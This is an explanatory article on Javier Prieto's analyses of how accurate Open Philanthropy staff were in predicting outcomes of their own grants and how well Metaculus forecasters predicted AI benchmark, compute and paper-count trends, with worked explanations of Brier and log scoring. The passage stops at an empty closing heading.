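# Javier Prieto on the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's grant predictions and of Metaculus's AI forecasts

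## Who Javier Prieto is and how forecasts are scored

Javier Prieto is a forecasting researcher who wrote two studies that compare predictions with what later happened. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), he analysed 743 predictions that staff at the funder Open Philanthropy had made about their own grants and had usually marked as true or false themselves. He found that their probabilities were reasonably accurate, except that they were overconfident when more than 90% sure. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), he analysed forecasts on 69 questions about artificial intelligence from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines public forecasts. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

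### Prieto and the funder

Prieto joined Open Philanthropy in 2021. He had degrees in physics and mathematics, had interned at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and had spent two years as a freelance "mathy tech person", in the words of his Open Philanthropy biography. He helped fund outside forecasting projects and helped Open Philanthropy with its own forecasts and evaluations. Benjamin Tereick, an economist who had studied long-term forecasting at Oxford, led this work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick* page, he took charge of the funder's Forecasting Fund in 2023 and ran the internal forecasting system.

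Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025. Prieto's latest stated title, on Coefficient Giving's *Javier Prieto* page, is Senior Program Associate, Forecasting. In a note of 25 February 2026 on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which it closed on 30 March. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

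Open Philanthropy staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, before Prieto worked there. According to the funder's *Internal Forecasts* page, the aim was to make explicit the predictions implicit in each decision so that staff could later assess their accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then mainly responsible for improving forecasting at the funder, explained in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that grant decisions depended on personal judgments, some about political campaigns in the near future and some about technology twenty years away. He had the impression that organisations in this position rarely put much effort into making such judgments more accurate. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was itself encouraging predictions without doing much to make sure anyone could check them later.

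Prieto reproduces a fuller list of reasons for forecasting from one of Muehlhauser's internal documents. Checking forecasts gives feedback that may improve later forecasts and so, in theory, later grants. Numbers are also more precise than words, since a colleague who writes that success "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. A written forecast records what the funder expected of a grantee before hindsight can distort its memory. Forecasts also help with accountability, because a funder that may never learn whether its grant caused a project to succeed can still learn whether the outcomes it predicted happened about as often as it said they would.

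That is an imperfect substitute for measuring impact, as Prieto acknowledged. In his slides for a June 2022 workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, he noted that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, and that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions. One reason is that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. For example, a grantmaker can accurately predict when a charity will hire its next two analysts and still back the wrong charity.

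Prieto also published a smaller scoring exercise, *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, in June 2023. Before the 2020 US election, the forecasting company Hypermind had collected forecasts for the funder on five national indicators, such as GDP and Covid deaths, once assuming that Donald Trump would win and once assuming that he would not. Prieto could check five of these forecasts after 2022, and only two beat a flat guess. On the two indicators where the choice of president seemed to matter most, the forecasters' error was larger than the difference they had predicted between the two election outcomes.

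### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Most people start out overconfident. Muehlhauser writes that when a typical person without training is 90% confident in a set of statements, only 70% of them might be true. A few hours of practice on trivia questions seems to correct much of this overconfidence, at least for trivia.

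Forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless. Someone who says "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything. Prieto makes the same point with a simplified market in which half of all shares rise each month. An investor who gives every share a 50% chance of rising will be calibrated but make no money, while one who could correctly identify shares with a 60% chance would do very well. The coin-tosser lacks resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

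Suppose four people forecast the same 100 events, and 50 of them happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Boris does some reading and sorts the events into two piles of 50, giving each event in the first pile an 80% chance and each event in the second 20%. In the first pile, 40 events happen, and in the second, 10 do. Ann and Boris are both perfectly calibrated, but only Boris has separated the likelier events from the less likely ones. Chen makes the same piles as Boris but is overconfident, giving them 95% and 5%. Dora also makes the same piles but mixes up the labels, so she gives 20% to the events that mostly happen and 80% to the ones that mostly don't.

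### The Brier score

The usual way to turn these differences into one number is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write each forecast as a probability $p_i$ and each outcome as $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap over all $n$ forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. Ann misses by 0.5 on every event, so she gets 0.5² = 0.25. When Boris says 80%, he misses by 0.2 four times in five and by 0.8 the fifth time, so his squared misses average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. His 20% forecasts also average 0.16.

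The score also splits into parts, by a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Let $f_p$ be the share of events that happened among those with forecast $p$, let $b$ be the base rate (the share that happened overall), and let $E$ stand for the average over all forecasts. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = E\left[(p - f_p)^2\right] - E\left[(f_p - b)^2\right] + b(1-b)$$

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often the events happened. The subtracted term is resolution, which measures how far the frequency of events in each group of forecasts differs from the overall frequency. The last term depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

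| Forecaster | Probabilities for the two piles | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Boris | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chen | 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Dora | 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Chen's overconfidence worsens his score a little, but he still beats Ann comfortably because his knowledge improves it by more than that. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) says a useful forecaster's resolution should be larger than their miscalibration, since otherwise they would have done better to repeat the base rate. Dora gets full credit for resolution because resolution in this technical sense measures information, even if the forecaster uses it backwards. It depends only on whether the piles differ, so the whole penalty for her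 swapped labels falls on miscalibration.

Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is a sensible benchmark only when about half the events happen. If one event in ten happens, always saying 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A score of 0.12 would be impressive on Ann's events, but here it is worse than the score from giving the base rate every time. So comparing Brier scores on different sets of questions doesn't show which forecasters were better.

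Forecasters use many different probabilities, so Prieto groups the forecasts into bands and calculates the share that came true in each band. When a band contains few forecasts, that share depends heavily on luck. If someone makes four predictions at 70%, the share that comes true can be 50% or 75%, but not 70%, however good the forecaster is.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome discourages exaggeration, which the plain distance would reward. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. With plain distance, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she should claim to be certain. With squared gaps, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Whatever she believes, she does best by reporting it truthfully, which makes this a strictly proper scoring rule. According to Waghmare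 and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

### Forecasts of numbers

Many of the Metaculus questions ask for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. The forecaster answers with a whole probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% over the possible values. Metaculus grades these with the log score, which compares the forecast with a flat one that treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. In *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, Prieto cuts the range into equal bins and calculates

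$$\text{log score} = \log_2(\text{probability of the true bin} \times \text{number of bins})$$

With ten bins, the flat forecast gives each of them 10% and scores $\log_2(1) = 0$. A forecaster who put 20% on the bin that turned out right scores 1, and one who put 40% there scores 2. Someone who put only 5% there scores −1. Each point means a doubling of the probability on the truth. (Statistics papers often flip the sign so that lower is better, as Waghmare and Ziegel do. On Metaculus, higher is better.)

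The log score has no lower limit, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Hypermind's forecasters expected between 100,000 and 300,000 Covid deaths by the end of 2022 and gave no probability to the actual figure, around 750,000, so *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* lists their log score as minus infinity.

This difference can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 1%, while another gave all ten 65%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.123. But the second has the better log score, 0.38 against 0.32 when measured relative to a flat 50% forecast, because the log score penalizes that single 1% so heavily. Both rules are proper, so forecasters can expect their best score under either by reporting their honest probabilities, but the rules can rank people differently when their forecasts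 are imperfect in different ways.

A positive log score can also be earned with little predictive skill, because it only requires beating a flat forecast. A reader of Prieto's 2023 study gave the example of the sum of two dice. A flat forecast gives each total from 2 to 12 a one in eleven chance, but 7 is six times as likely as 2. Someone who knows the true odds will average about 0.19 over many rolls without having any idea how the next roll will land. Prieto replied that he agreed forecasts should be compared with a better starting point than the flat forecast where one exists. He had assumed that there wasn't one for the AI questions. That is debatable for a quantity with a steady past trend, where extending the line might already beat a flat forecast.

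The log score also doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. To check for bias, Prieto uses what can be called the outcome percentile, which is the share of the forecast's probability that lay at or below the true value. Say a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a conference draws 200 people or fewer, a 50% chance of 300 or fewer, and a 90% chance of 500 or fewer. If 300 people come, the outcome percentile is 0.5. If 500 come, it is 0.9, and the forecast was on the low side. A good forecaster should see a percentile of 0.9 or above about one time in ten, so a single high one doesn't show bias, but a long run of them means that she keeps guessing too low.

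For a calibrated forecaster, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, treat each forecast as a bundle of yes/no predictions. Her 10% mark is a claim that the true value has a 10% chance of landing at or below it, so over many questions this should happen 10% of the time. In those cases, and only those, the outcome percentile is 0.1 or less. The same goes for her 20% mark, which leaves another 10% of outcomes between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up the scale. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative curve and $Y$ the outcome, the argument for a smooth distribution takes one line:

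$$P(F(Y) \le u) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(u)) = u$$

According to *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026), she doesn't need to know the true odds of everything for this to work, because suitable calibration is enough. Whole numbers, such as a headcount, need a small adjustment because the probability is concentrated on separate values. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the standard adjustment, which uses a random draw to spread out the probability at each value.

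The shape of a percentile chart can therefore show what is wrong with the forecasts, and the survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists the possible shapes. If the percentiles pile up at both ends, the distributions were too narrow and the truth often fell outside them. A hump in the middle means the distributions were too wide, and a lean to one side means bias. But with only seventy questions, each tenth of the scale should hold about seven outcomes, and luck alone will put four in one tenth and ten in another.

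An even spread doesn't prove skill either. A weather forecaster who gives the same historical range of July temperatures every July day will get one, for the same reason that the coin-tosser is calibrated. Opposite biases can also cancel out in the chart. If a crowd guesses too low on half its questions, so that those percentiles are scattered above 0.5, and too high on the other half, so that the rest are scattered below it, the combined chart can be flat. The bias is visible only when the two kinds of question are charted separately.

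## Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants

Grant investigators at Open Philanthropy research possible grants and justify their recommendations in internal write-ups. The write-up template includes an optional table for predictions, with columns for a probability, an outcome, a date, and a score to fill in later. One tip is to scan the write-up for "expectations or worries you could make predictions about".

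For his June 2022 workshop, hosted by the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Prieto filled in a sample table with a 40% chance that the institute would run a workshop on forecasting existential risks by July. He marked the prediction true because he was at that workshop. Real predictions included a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018, and an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. Write-ups had between three and eight predictions each, or about one for every million dollars granted.

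Once the funder approves a grant, the predictions about it go into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores them then, since she is already finding out how the first grant went. Otherwise the funder asks her to score them after their dates have passed. Investigators usually score their own predictions, because they are in touch with the grantees and few colleagues would know the answers. The database then produces a chart of each investigator's calibration for her to see.

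On 16 March 2022 the database held 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,448 were not yet due and 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false. Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had scored 743 as true or false and marked 115 as "not assessed", and the other 487 were overdue for scoring. Staff left predictions unassessed because the wording was too vague, checking would take too long, the prediction depended on a condition that was never met, or the grant never happened. Prieto's results therefore cover 55% of the predictions that were due.

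### Good calibration, weak resolution

Prieto sorted the 743 scored predictions into ten bands. The last column here follows from his counts.

| Stated probability | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 100 | 64% |
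| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 8 | 62.5% |

A prediction on the border between two bands belongs to the lower one, so a 70% prediction is in the 60–70% row. Staff liked round numbers, so many of the predictions in the 50–60% row were probably at exactly 60%. That would make the row's 64% success rate closer to what staff predicted than a comparison with the 55% midpoint suggests.

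The table is enough to rebuild most of the Brier score. Of the 743 predictions, 382 came true, a base rate of 0.514, so the base-rate term is 0.514 × 0.486 = 0.250. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's share true and the base rate, weighted by the number of predictions in the row. In the lowest row, the gap is 0.114 − 0.514 = −0.400, which squares to 0.160. Multiplied by 44/743, this adds 0.0095. The 40–50% row has more than three times as many predictions but adds only 0.0007, because its predictions came true almost as often as predictions in general. The ten rows add up to a resolution of 0.037.

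Miscalibration requires the average stated probability in each row, and Prieto gives that only for the lowest one (6%). Using the middle of each band instead produces 0.0037, which agrees with the 0.004 on his slides. The whole score is then

$$0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217$$

A miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between what staff predicted and what happened, which is good. The resolution is much less impressive, since a perfect forecaster would have reached 0.25. Staff separated likely events from unlikely ones about as well as someone who sorts them into two equal groups, one where 69% happen and one where 31% do. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.250, so the investigators' knowledge of their grants improved the score by only 0.033.

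The individual scores on Prieto's slides look a little better than the mean. Half of the predictions put at least 60% on what happened, and a quarter put at least 75% on it. Another quarter put 50% or less on it. The median score was 0.160, well below the mean, because a few confident mistakes raised the latter. A 90% prediction that fails, for example, scores 0.81.

Luke Muehlhauser's explanation for the contrast is that people can become well calibrated simply by learning the limits of their knowledge through reflection and training, whereas resolution requires gathering information about each question. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. If he is right, better scores would require much more time per forecast. Prieto was unsure that this would be worth it for people whose main job is making grants.

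A reader suggested that the choice of questions might also be responsible. People may write predictions about whatever they are most unsure of, which leaves little room for high or low probabilities. To avoid this in his own forecasts, he sometimes rolled dice to set the threshold, such as the number of European countries in which a grantee would have staff. Prieto agreed that the choice of questions might be part of the problem. The data cannot separate the two explanations, though Open Philanthropy could test Muehlhauser's by giving investigators an extra hour on a random selection of their predictions.

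For comparison, Prieto cites a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research project on forecasting world events. Metaculus's community averaged 0.150 on yes/no questions in May 2022. He warns that the questions were very different. Both projects also averaged each forecaster's score over time, including updates, whereas grant investigators made one forecast and never revised it. Being able to revise a forecast a week before the answer comes out is an advantage over having to commit two years earlier. So these scores don't show that grantmakers were worse forecasters than Metaculus users.

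### Overconfidence above 90% and elsewhere

Prieto's finding that staff were overconfident when more than 90% sure rests on eight predictions, of which five came true.

To show how uncertain each row's success rate is, Prieto starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely, then updates on the results. With $T$ true predictions and $F$ false ones, this gives a Beta$(T+1, F+1)$ distribution. For the top row that is Beta(6, 4), and 90% of it lies between about 0.35 and 0.83. This is a wide range, but the true success rate was probably below 90%. If each of the eight predictions had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would have been false only about once in 170 tries.

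That is decent but not conclusive evidence of some overconfidence. Prieto had ten rows, so one could look odd by chance. One or two people, or a single grant that went badly, could also account for all three failures. Predictions of exactly 90% are in the row below, where 34 of 41 came true. The same method gives that row a range of roughly 71% to 90%, so its forecasts may have been well calibrated.

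One reader, Charles Dillon, thought the overconfidence went further. In the two lowest rows events happened more often than staff expected, and in the three highest they happened less often. Each gap might be luck, he argued, but together they pointed the same way. (It may seem odd to call a forecast of 6% overconfident when 11% of such events happen. But a 6% chance that something happens is a 94% chance that it doesn't, and here it failed to happen only 89% of the time.)

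Prieto called this a very good point and ran three checks:

- He pooled all predictions into two groups, below and above 50%. Both groups leaned towards overconfidence, but their 90% intervals still included perfect calibration.
- He calculated Metaculus's overconfidence score, where anything between 0 and 1 indicates overconfidence, and got 0.175. He didn't know how to put a margin of error on it.
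- He fitted a straight line to the ten points of the calibration chart. A slope of 1 would mean that events became 10 points more frequent for every 10 points of added confidence, and overconfidence makes the slope smaller. The 95% interval was 0.772 to 0.996, which he considered the strongest evidence of the three.

However, a line through ten points gives the eight predictions in the top row as much weight as the 151 in the 40–50% row. Another reader, Dan Keys, recommended treating each of the 743 predictions as a separate data point. Doing this, with the middle of each band as the stated probability, gives a slope of about 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to just under 1. Without the top eight predictions, the slope is 0.87 and the upper end of the interval rises to 1.03. Dillon was probably right that the overconfidence extended beyond the top row, but it was mild, and the evidence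 for it still depends partly on those eight predictions.

The overconfidence may also have come from a minority of staff. Keys pointed out that well-calibrated forecasters use extreme probabilities less often, so a quarter of the staff could make half of the predictions above 80%. Prieto did find large differences in calibration between individuals. He suggested that the typical investigator should be less bold, but that people should check their own calibration charts before adjusting.

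### Forecasts further ahead were no worse

About half of the predictions had a time horizon of two years or less, and 13% had a horizon of at least four years. Prieto expected the longer-range predictions to be less accurate, all else being equal, but found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon.

He doubted that this meant distant events were just as predictable. Investigators chose their own questions, so they may have avoided long-range ones that looked hopeless and chosen ones about well-defined processes. For example, a research grant might come with a prediction about what the study will find. A two-year delay to the study would lengthen the horizon without making the finding harder to predict.

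Results from other forecasting projects give some support to this explanation. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew. It also fell, though less clearly, on Metaculus, where users write most of the questions but everyone can answer them. On PredictionBook, where people choose what to predict, longer-range forecasts scored better. Prieto treated question selection as a working hypothesis and hoped to test it on data from Hypermind, whose clients commission the questions.

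Staff began recording forecasts in early 2016, so no prediction scored by March 2022 could have had a horizon much longer than six years. Those with horizons of four years or more had to come from roughly the first two years of the practice. The finding therefore covers horizons of only a few years. It is also limited to questions that forecasters picked for themselves.

### Choosing and scoring one's own questions

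Self-scoring could make the results look better than they should. An investigator judging whether an expert thinks a grantee's work is "very good" has some freedom to interpret the expert's answer, and may favour her own prediction without noticing. She can also influence some of the outcomes she predicts, such as whether the funder will want to renew a grant. Prieto saw no easy way around this, since outsiders would usually have to ask the investigator what happened.

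The missing scores could distort the results in either direction. Many of the 487 overdue predictions belonged to active grants that the funder might renew, and those grants may have been going better than average. If so, their predictions came true more often than the ones in the table. This would worsen the calibration of someone who had said 60% but improve that of someone who had said 95%. Prieto also cautioned that he had formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data, and called the analysis "narrative speculations" rather than hypothesis testing.

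He could not properly test for optimism either, because only 2% of predictions were about something bad happening. But if staff had been generally too hopeful about their grantees, far fewer predictions should have come true than they expected. In fact, 51% came true, and the stated probabilities averaged around 50%. Keys also concluded from the chart that optimism was probably not a major problem.

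A reader with the username karthik-t had the more basic worry that investigators who choose what to predict may pick the easy parts of a project, or the unimportant parts where a mistake would be less embarrassing. Their accuracy would then be weak evidence of their judgment on the questions that decide whether a grant is good. He proposed that a colleague read the write-up and ask for predictions on whatever seemed to matter most. For a grant on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, the colleague might ask whether anyone will use such a trial for a major disease by a certain date.

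Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar. He had the opposite worry about importance, that people might spend no more effort on crucial questions than on others because a mistake counts the same on all of them. He also doubted that the proposal would be easy to expand. A colleague needs a lot of background to ask good questions about a grant, investigators have little time to provide it, and most of the information is confidential.

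The charity evaluator GiveWell has been more open. It publishes forecasts on its grant pages, and in November 2024 it launched a Metaculus page to get outside feedback on some of its predictions (GiveWell 2024). Other people can make their own forecasts there on the same questions. Open Philanthropy's system had only one forecast per question, so Prieto could not tell whether a poor score was due to a poor forecaster or a hard question.

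### Was the exercise useful?

Open Philanthropy checked its forecasts partly to improve later ones, but Prieto wrote in his slides, "We don't seem to be getting more accurate over time."

He also wrote that he was "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to do well on it. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on a given question, but people can still choose easier questions or mark a doubtful case as true. If the funder had rewarded good scores, it might have got better scores without better judgment. A commenter raised a different concern, that an investigator who wants a grant approved might give a probability above 90% to sound convincing, which could explain some of the failures in the top row.

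The colleagues who saw little value in the predictions objected that the predictions had little connection with decisions, and that the questions easiest to score precisely are often not the most relevant. When asked how the forecasts affected grants, Prieto said he wasn't sure and would defer to the decision-makers, but he thought they treated the forecasts as one piece of evidence among others. On the slides, he wondered whether investigators should make fewer predictions about individual grants and more about broad questions of strategy. This would address his point that good foresight is not enough for good decisions.

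The same question came up on a larger scale in 2026, around the time the funder closed its Forecasting Fund. Marcus Abramovitch (2026), once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results. He contrasted this with other causes, where donations had freed hens from cages or saved lives from malaria. He thought forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on, and that forecasting felt productive mainly because it was fun. He added that donors who make risky bets in the hope of a few big successes also have to stop when the successes don't come.

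The total is in dispute. *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded* (2026) puts the funder's share at about $50 million over nearly a decade. It concedes that spending tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return, but defends the early funding of sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, which many thousands of people consult without making forecasts themselves.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and declared his conflict of interest, defended the field in a reply to Abramovitch (2026). He wrote that his institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not share most of the details. He did cite a forecasting tournament that helped inspire the funder to call for better AI benchmarks. He admitted that forecasting research still had "a ton of flaws" and that its impact was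 far from what he had hoped. Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the confidential work was useful, which outsiders can't check.

In another reply, the economist Eva Vivalt, who is involved in a platform for forecasting research results, said she uses forecasts to work out how large an experiment needs to be. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, commenting on Abramovitch's essay, saw little value in paying for even more precise calibration, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. He thought the best argument for forecasting was that the process makes people ask useful questions, break their reasoning into parts and state their disagreements openly.

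Open Philanthropy's investigators got some of that benefit whenever they turned a vague hope into a dated prediction, and Coefficient Giving still has its grantmakers do this. But the investigators missed differences much larger than the one between 63% and 65%. They often could not tell a grantee with an even chance of reaching its goal from one that was very likely to succeed, a difference that matters to a funder choosing between the two.

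## Metaculus forecasts of AI progress

Prieto's second study tests the forecasts of a crowd instead of those of individual grantmakers. Dozens of people answer each Metaculus question, and the site combines their answers. Others had already assessed the crowd's AI forecasts and disagreed about how accurate they were.

### Earlier analyses

Charles Dillon, who later commented on Prieto's grant study, reviewed 64 resolved AI questions in July 2021. Of these, 41 were about whether a development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. That suggests forecasters expected too much progress, but Dillon considered the evidence weak, partly because a general slowdown would make many such forecasts fail together. Another 16 questions had numerical answers. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, so the crowd didn't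 lean either way, but it was badly overconfident. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have.

In *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, Vasco Grilo (2023) reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 on all questions. He called this close to random. Predicting the category's base rate for every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.232. But the category had only about 50 settled questions, and the site files other AI questions under different headings. The Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records, did much better in the same category, scoring 0.168.

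Metaculus (2023) replied in May with an analysis of all 152 AI questions settled by then. On the 64 yes/no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182, while always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus argued that 0.207 is far from chance, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse on events with a true probability between 30% and 70%. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* used a stricter baseline, a running estimate of the base rate from earlier questions, which scored 0.248 on AI questions, compared with 0.210 for the Community Prediction.

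For the 88 numerical questions, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every possible cut-off (will the value be below 10, below 11, and so on). A flat forecast scored 0.172, the Community Prediction 0.096 and the more sophisticated Metaculus prediction 0.103, no better than the Community Prediction. One of the reply's authors explained in a comment that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions about AI, and that the Metaculus prediction pushes the crowd's forecasts further towards the extremes. This is relevant to Prieto's study, which scores the Metaculus prediction on numerical questions only.

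### The tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019, and the tournament began on 14 December 2020. In its three rounds, people forecast AI progress roughly 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Under Metaculus's published rules, the best forecasters would share $43,500, and another $6,500 would go to essays on the long-term future of AI. Forecasters had to answer every question in a round to win a prize for it.

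Forecasters also had to answer some questions that would resolve only after the prizes were awarded, so these questions could not affect the rankings. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) explains that the organisers wanted forecasts over many time horizons to see how accuracy changes with horizon. The longest horizons were more than six years.

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each, Prieto took the Metaculus prediction at the moment the question closed, between four months and two years before the date it asked about. The questions fell into four categories:

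- 32 asked for the best score on a benchmark, such as one for detecting objects in photographs.
- 17 asked how many preprints would appear in a subfield of machine learning.
- 10 were about computing, including the performance of the world's top 500 supercomputers and the value for money of graphics cards.
- 10 were about economic indicators, such as Alphabet's market value or the weight of technology companies in the S&P 500.

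To see how he measured bias, suppose a question asks for the best accuracy on an image benchmark next January, in a range from 80% to 90%. The current record is 81%. The crowd puts 40% of its probability between 80 and 82, 30% between 82 and 84, 15% between 84 and 86, 10% between 86 and 88, and 5% above 88. The answer turns out to be 87. The first three bands contain 85% of the probability and the answer is halfway through the fourth, so the outcome percentile is 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, which means the crowd expected too little progress.

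If the question had asked for the error rate, a lower number would have meant faster progress, and the same result would have had a percentile of 0.10. Prieto reversed the scale on questions like this, so that a high percentile always means the crowd underestimated progress and a low one means it overestimated progress.

### Errors in opposite directions

Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed spread of percentiles and an even one. The gap was about 13 percentage points, and with 69 questions it would have to be about 16 to be significant at the 5% level.

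The categories look quite different when separated. These averages and intervals follow from his figures for each question:

| Category | Questions | Average outcome percentile | 95% interval | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.54 | 1.21 |
| Computing | 10 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.32 | 1.00 |
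| All | 69 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.70 |

An unbiased crowd should average about 0.5. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of papers. They also seem to have slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but the interval for those indicators includes 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Pooling the questions hides this because errors in opposite directions cancel out. All 14 outcomes above 0.8 came from benchmarks, and 16 of the 20 lowest outcomes came from the other three categories.

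Prieto found that the interval for benchmarks doesn't overlap with those for computing and paper counts, and overlaps with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. Prieto also ran a regression, in which each of the other categories had significantly lower percentiles than benchmarks, with all p-values below 0.01.

Both checks treat the questions as independent, but many are near-duplicates. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 measures, most at two or three dates. If forecasters misjudged a benchmark in 2021, they probably misjudged it in 2022 too. Averaging the percentiles within each measure first, so that each measure counts once, gives an overall average of 0.62, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.78. This still suggests underestimation, but the interval now includes 0.5, the value expected from an unbiased crowd. The result for paper counts is more solid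 because the average is below 0.5 in all six subfields.

### What went wrong on individual questions

Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest misses, but his notes on the benchmark questions suggest that forecasters often expected the current record to stand. In early 2021 they forecast what the best score on COCO, an object-detection benchmark, would be that June. They put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the record at the time. A new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed, and the answer was 58.7, at the 97th percentile of their forecast. Prieto thought the improvement looked unsurprising on a chart of previous years. On another image benchmark, he suspected that forecasters had fixated on the existing record as months passed without news.

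The median forecast was only 1.3 points too low, even though the result fell at the 97th percentile of the forecast distribution. On every benchmark question except one, the median was within 8% of the answer. The forecasters' main problem was that their distributions were too narrow, so even an ordinary improvement fell near the edge.

On three benchmark questions, nobody beat the existing best result and the answer was at or near the lowest value the question allowed, which gives a percentile of about zero. Two of these were about the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Prieto called the percentile for one of them "slightly fake" because much of the crowd's probability was concentrated at that lowest value. Excluding these three questions would raise the average percentile for benchmarks to 0.69 and make the underestimation look larger.

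Prieto attributes the errors on paper counts to forecasters betting that exponential growth would continue. They expected about 9,600 new preprints on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, but there were about 8,100.

Among the computing questions, forecasters did worst on two about the performance per dollar of the best graphics cards. The median forecast for January 2022 was almost three times too high. Prieto blamed a temporary jump in prices, caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Without these two questions, the average percentile for computing rises only from 0.24 to 0.30, but the average log score rises from −0.60 to 0.97.

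Prieto also wrote that when forecasts were too optimistic, the answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. His figures don't support this. They show 14 answers below the 10th percentile and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. But if the forecasts had been calibrated, only one answer would have fallen below the 10th percentile for every four between the 10th and the 50th, so the optimistic forecasts were still badly wrong more often than they should have been.

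### How accurate were the forecasts?

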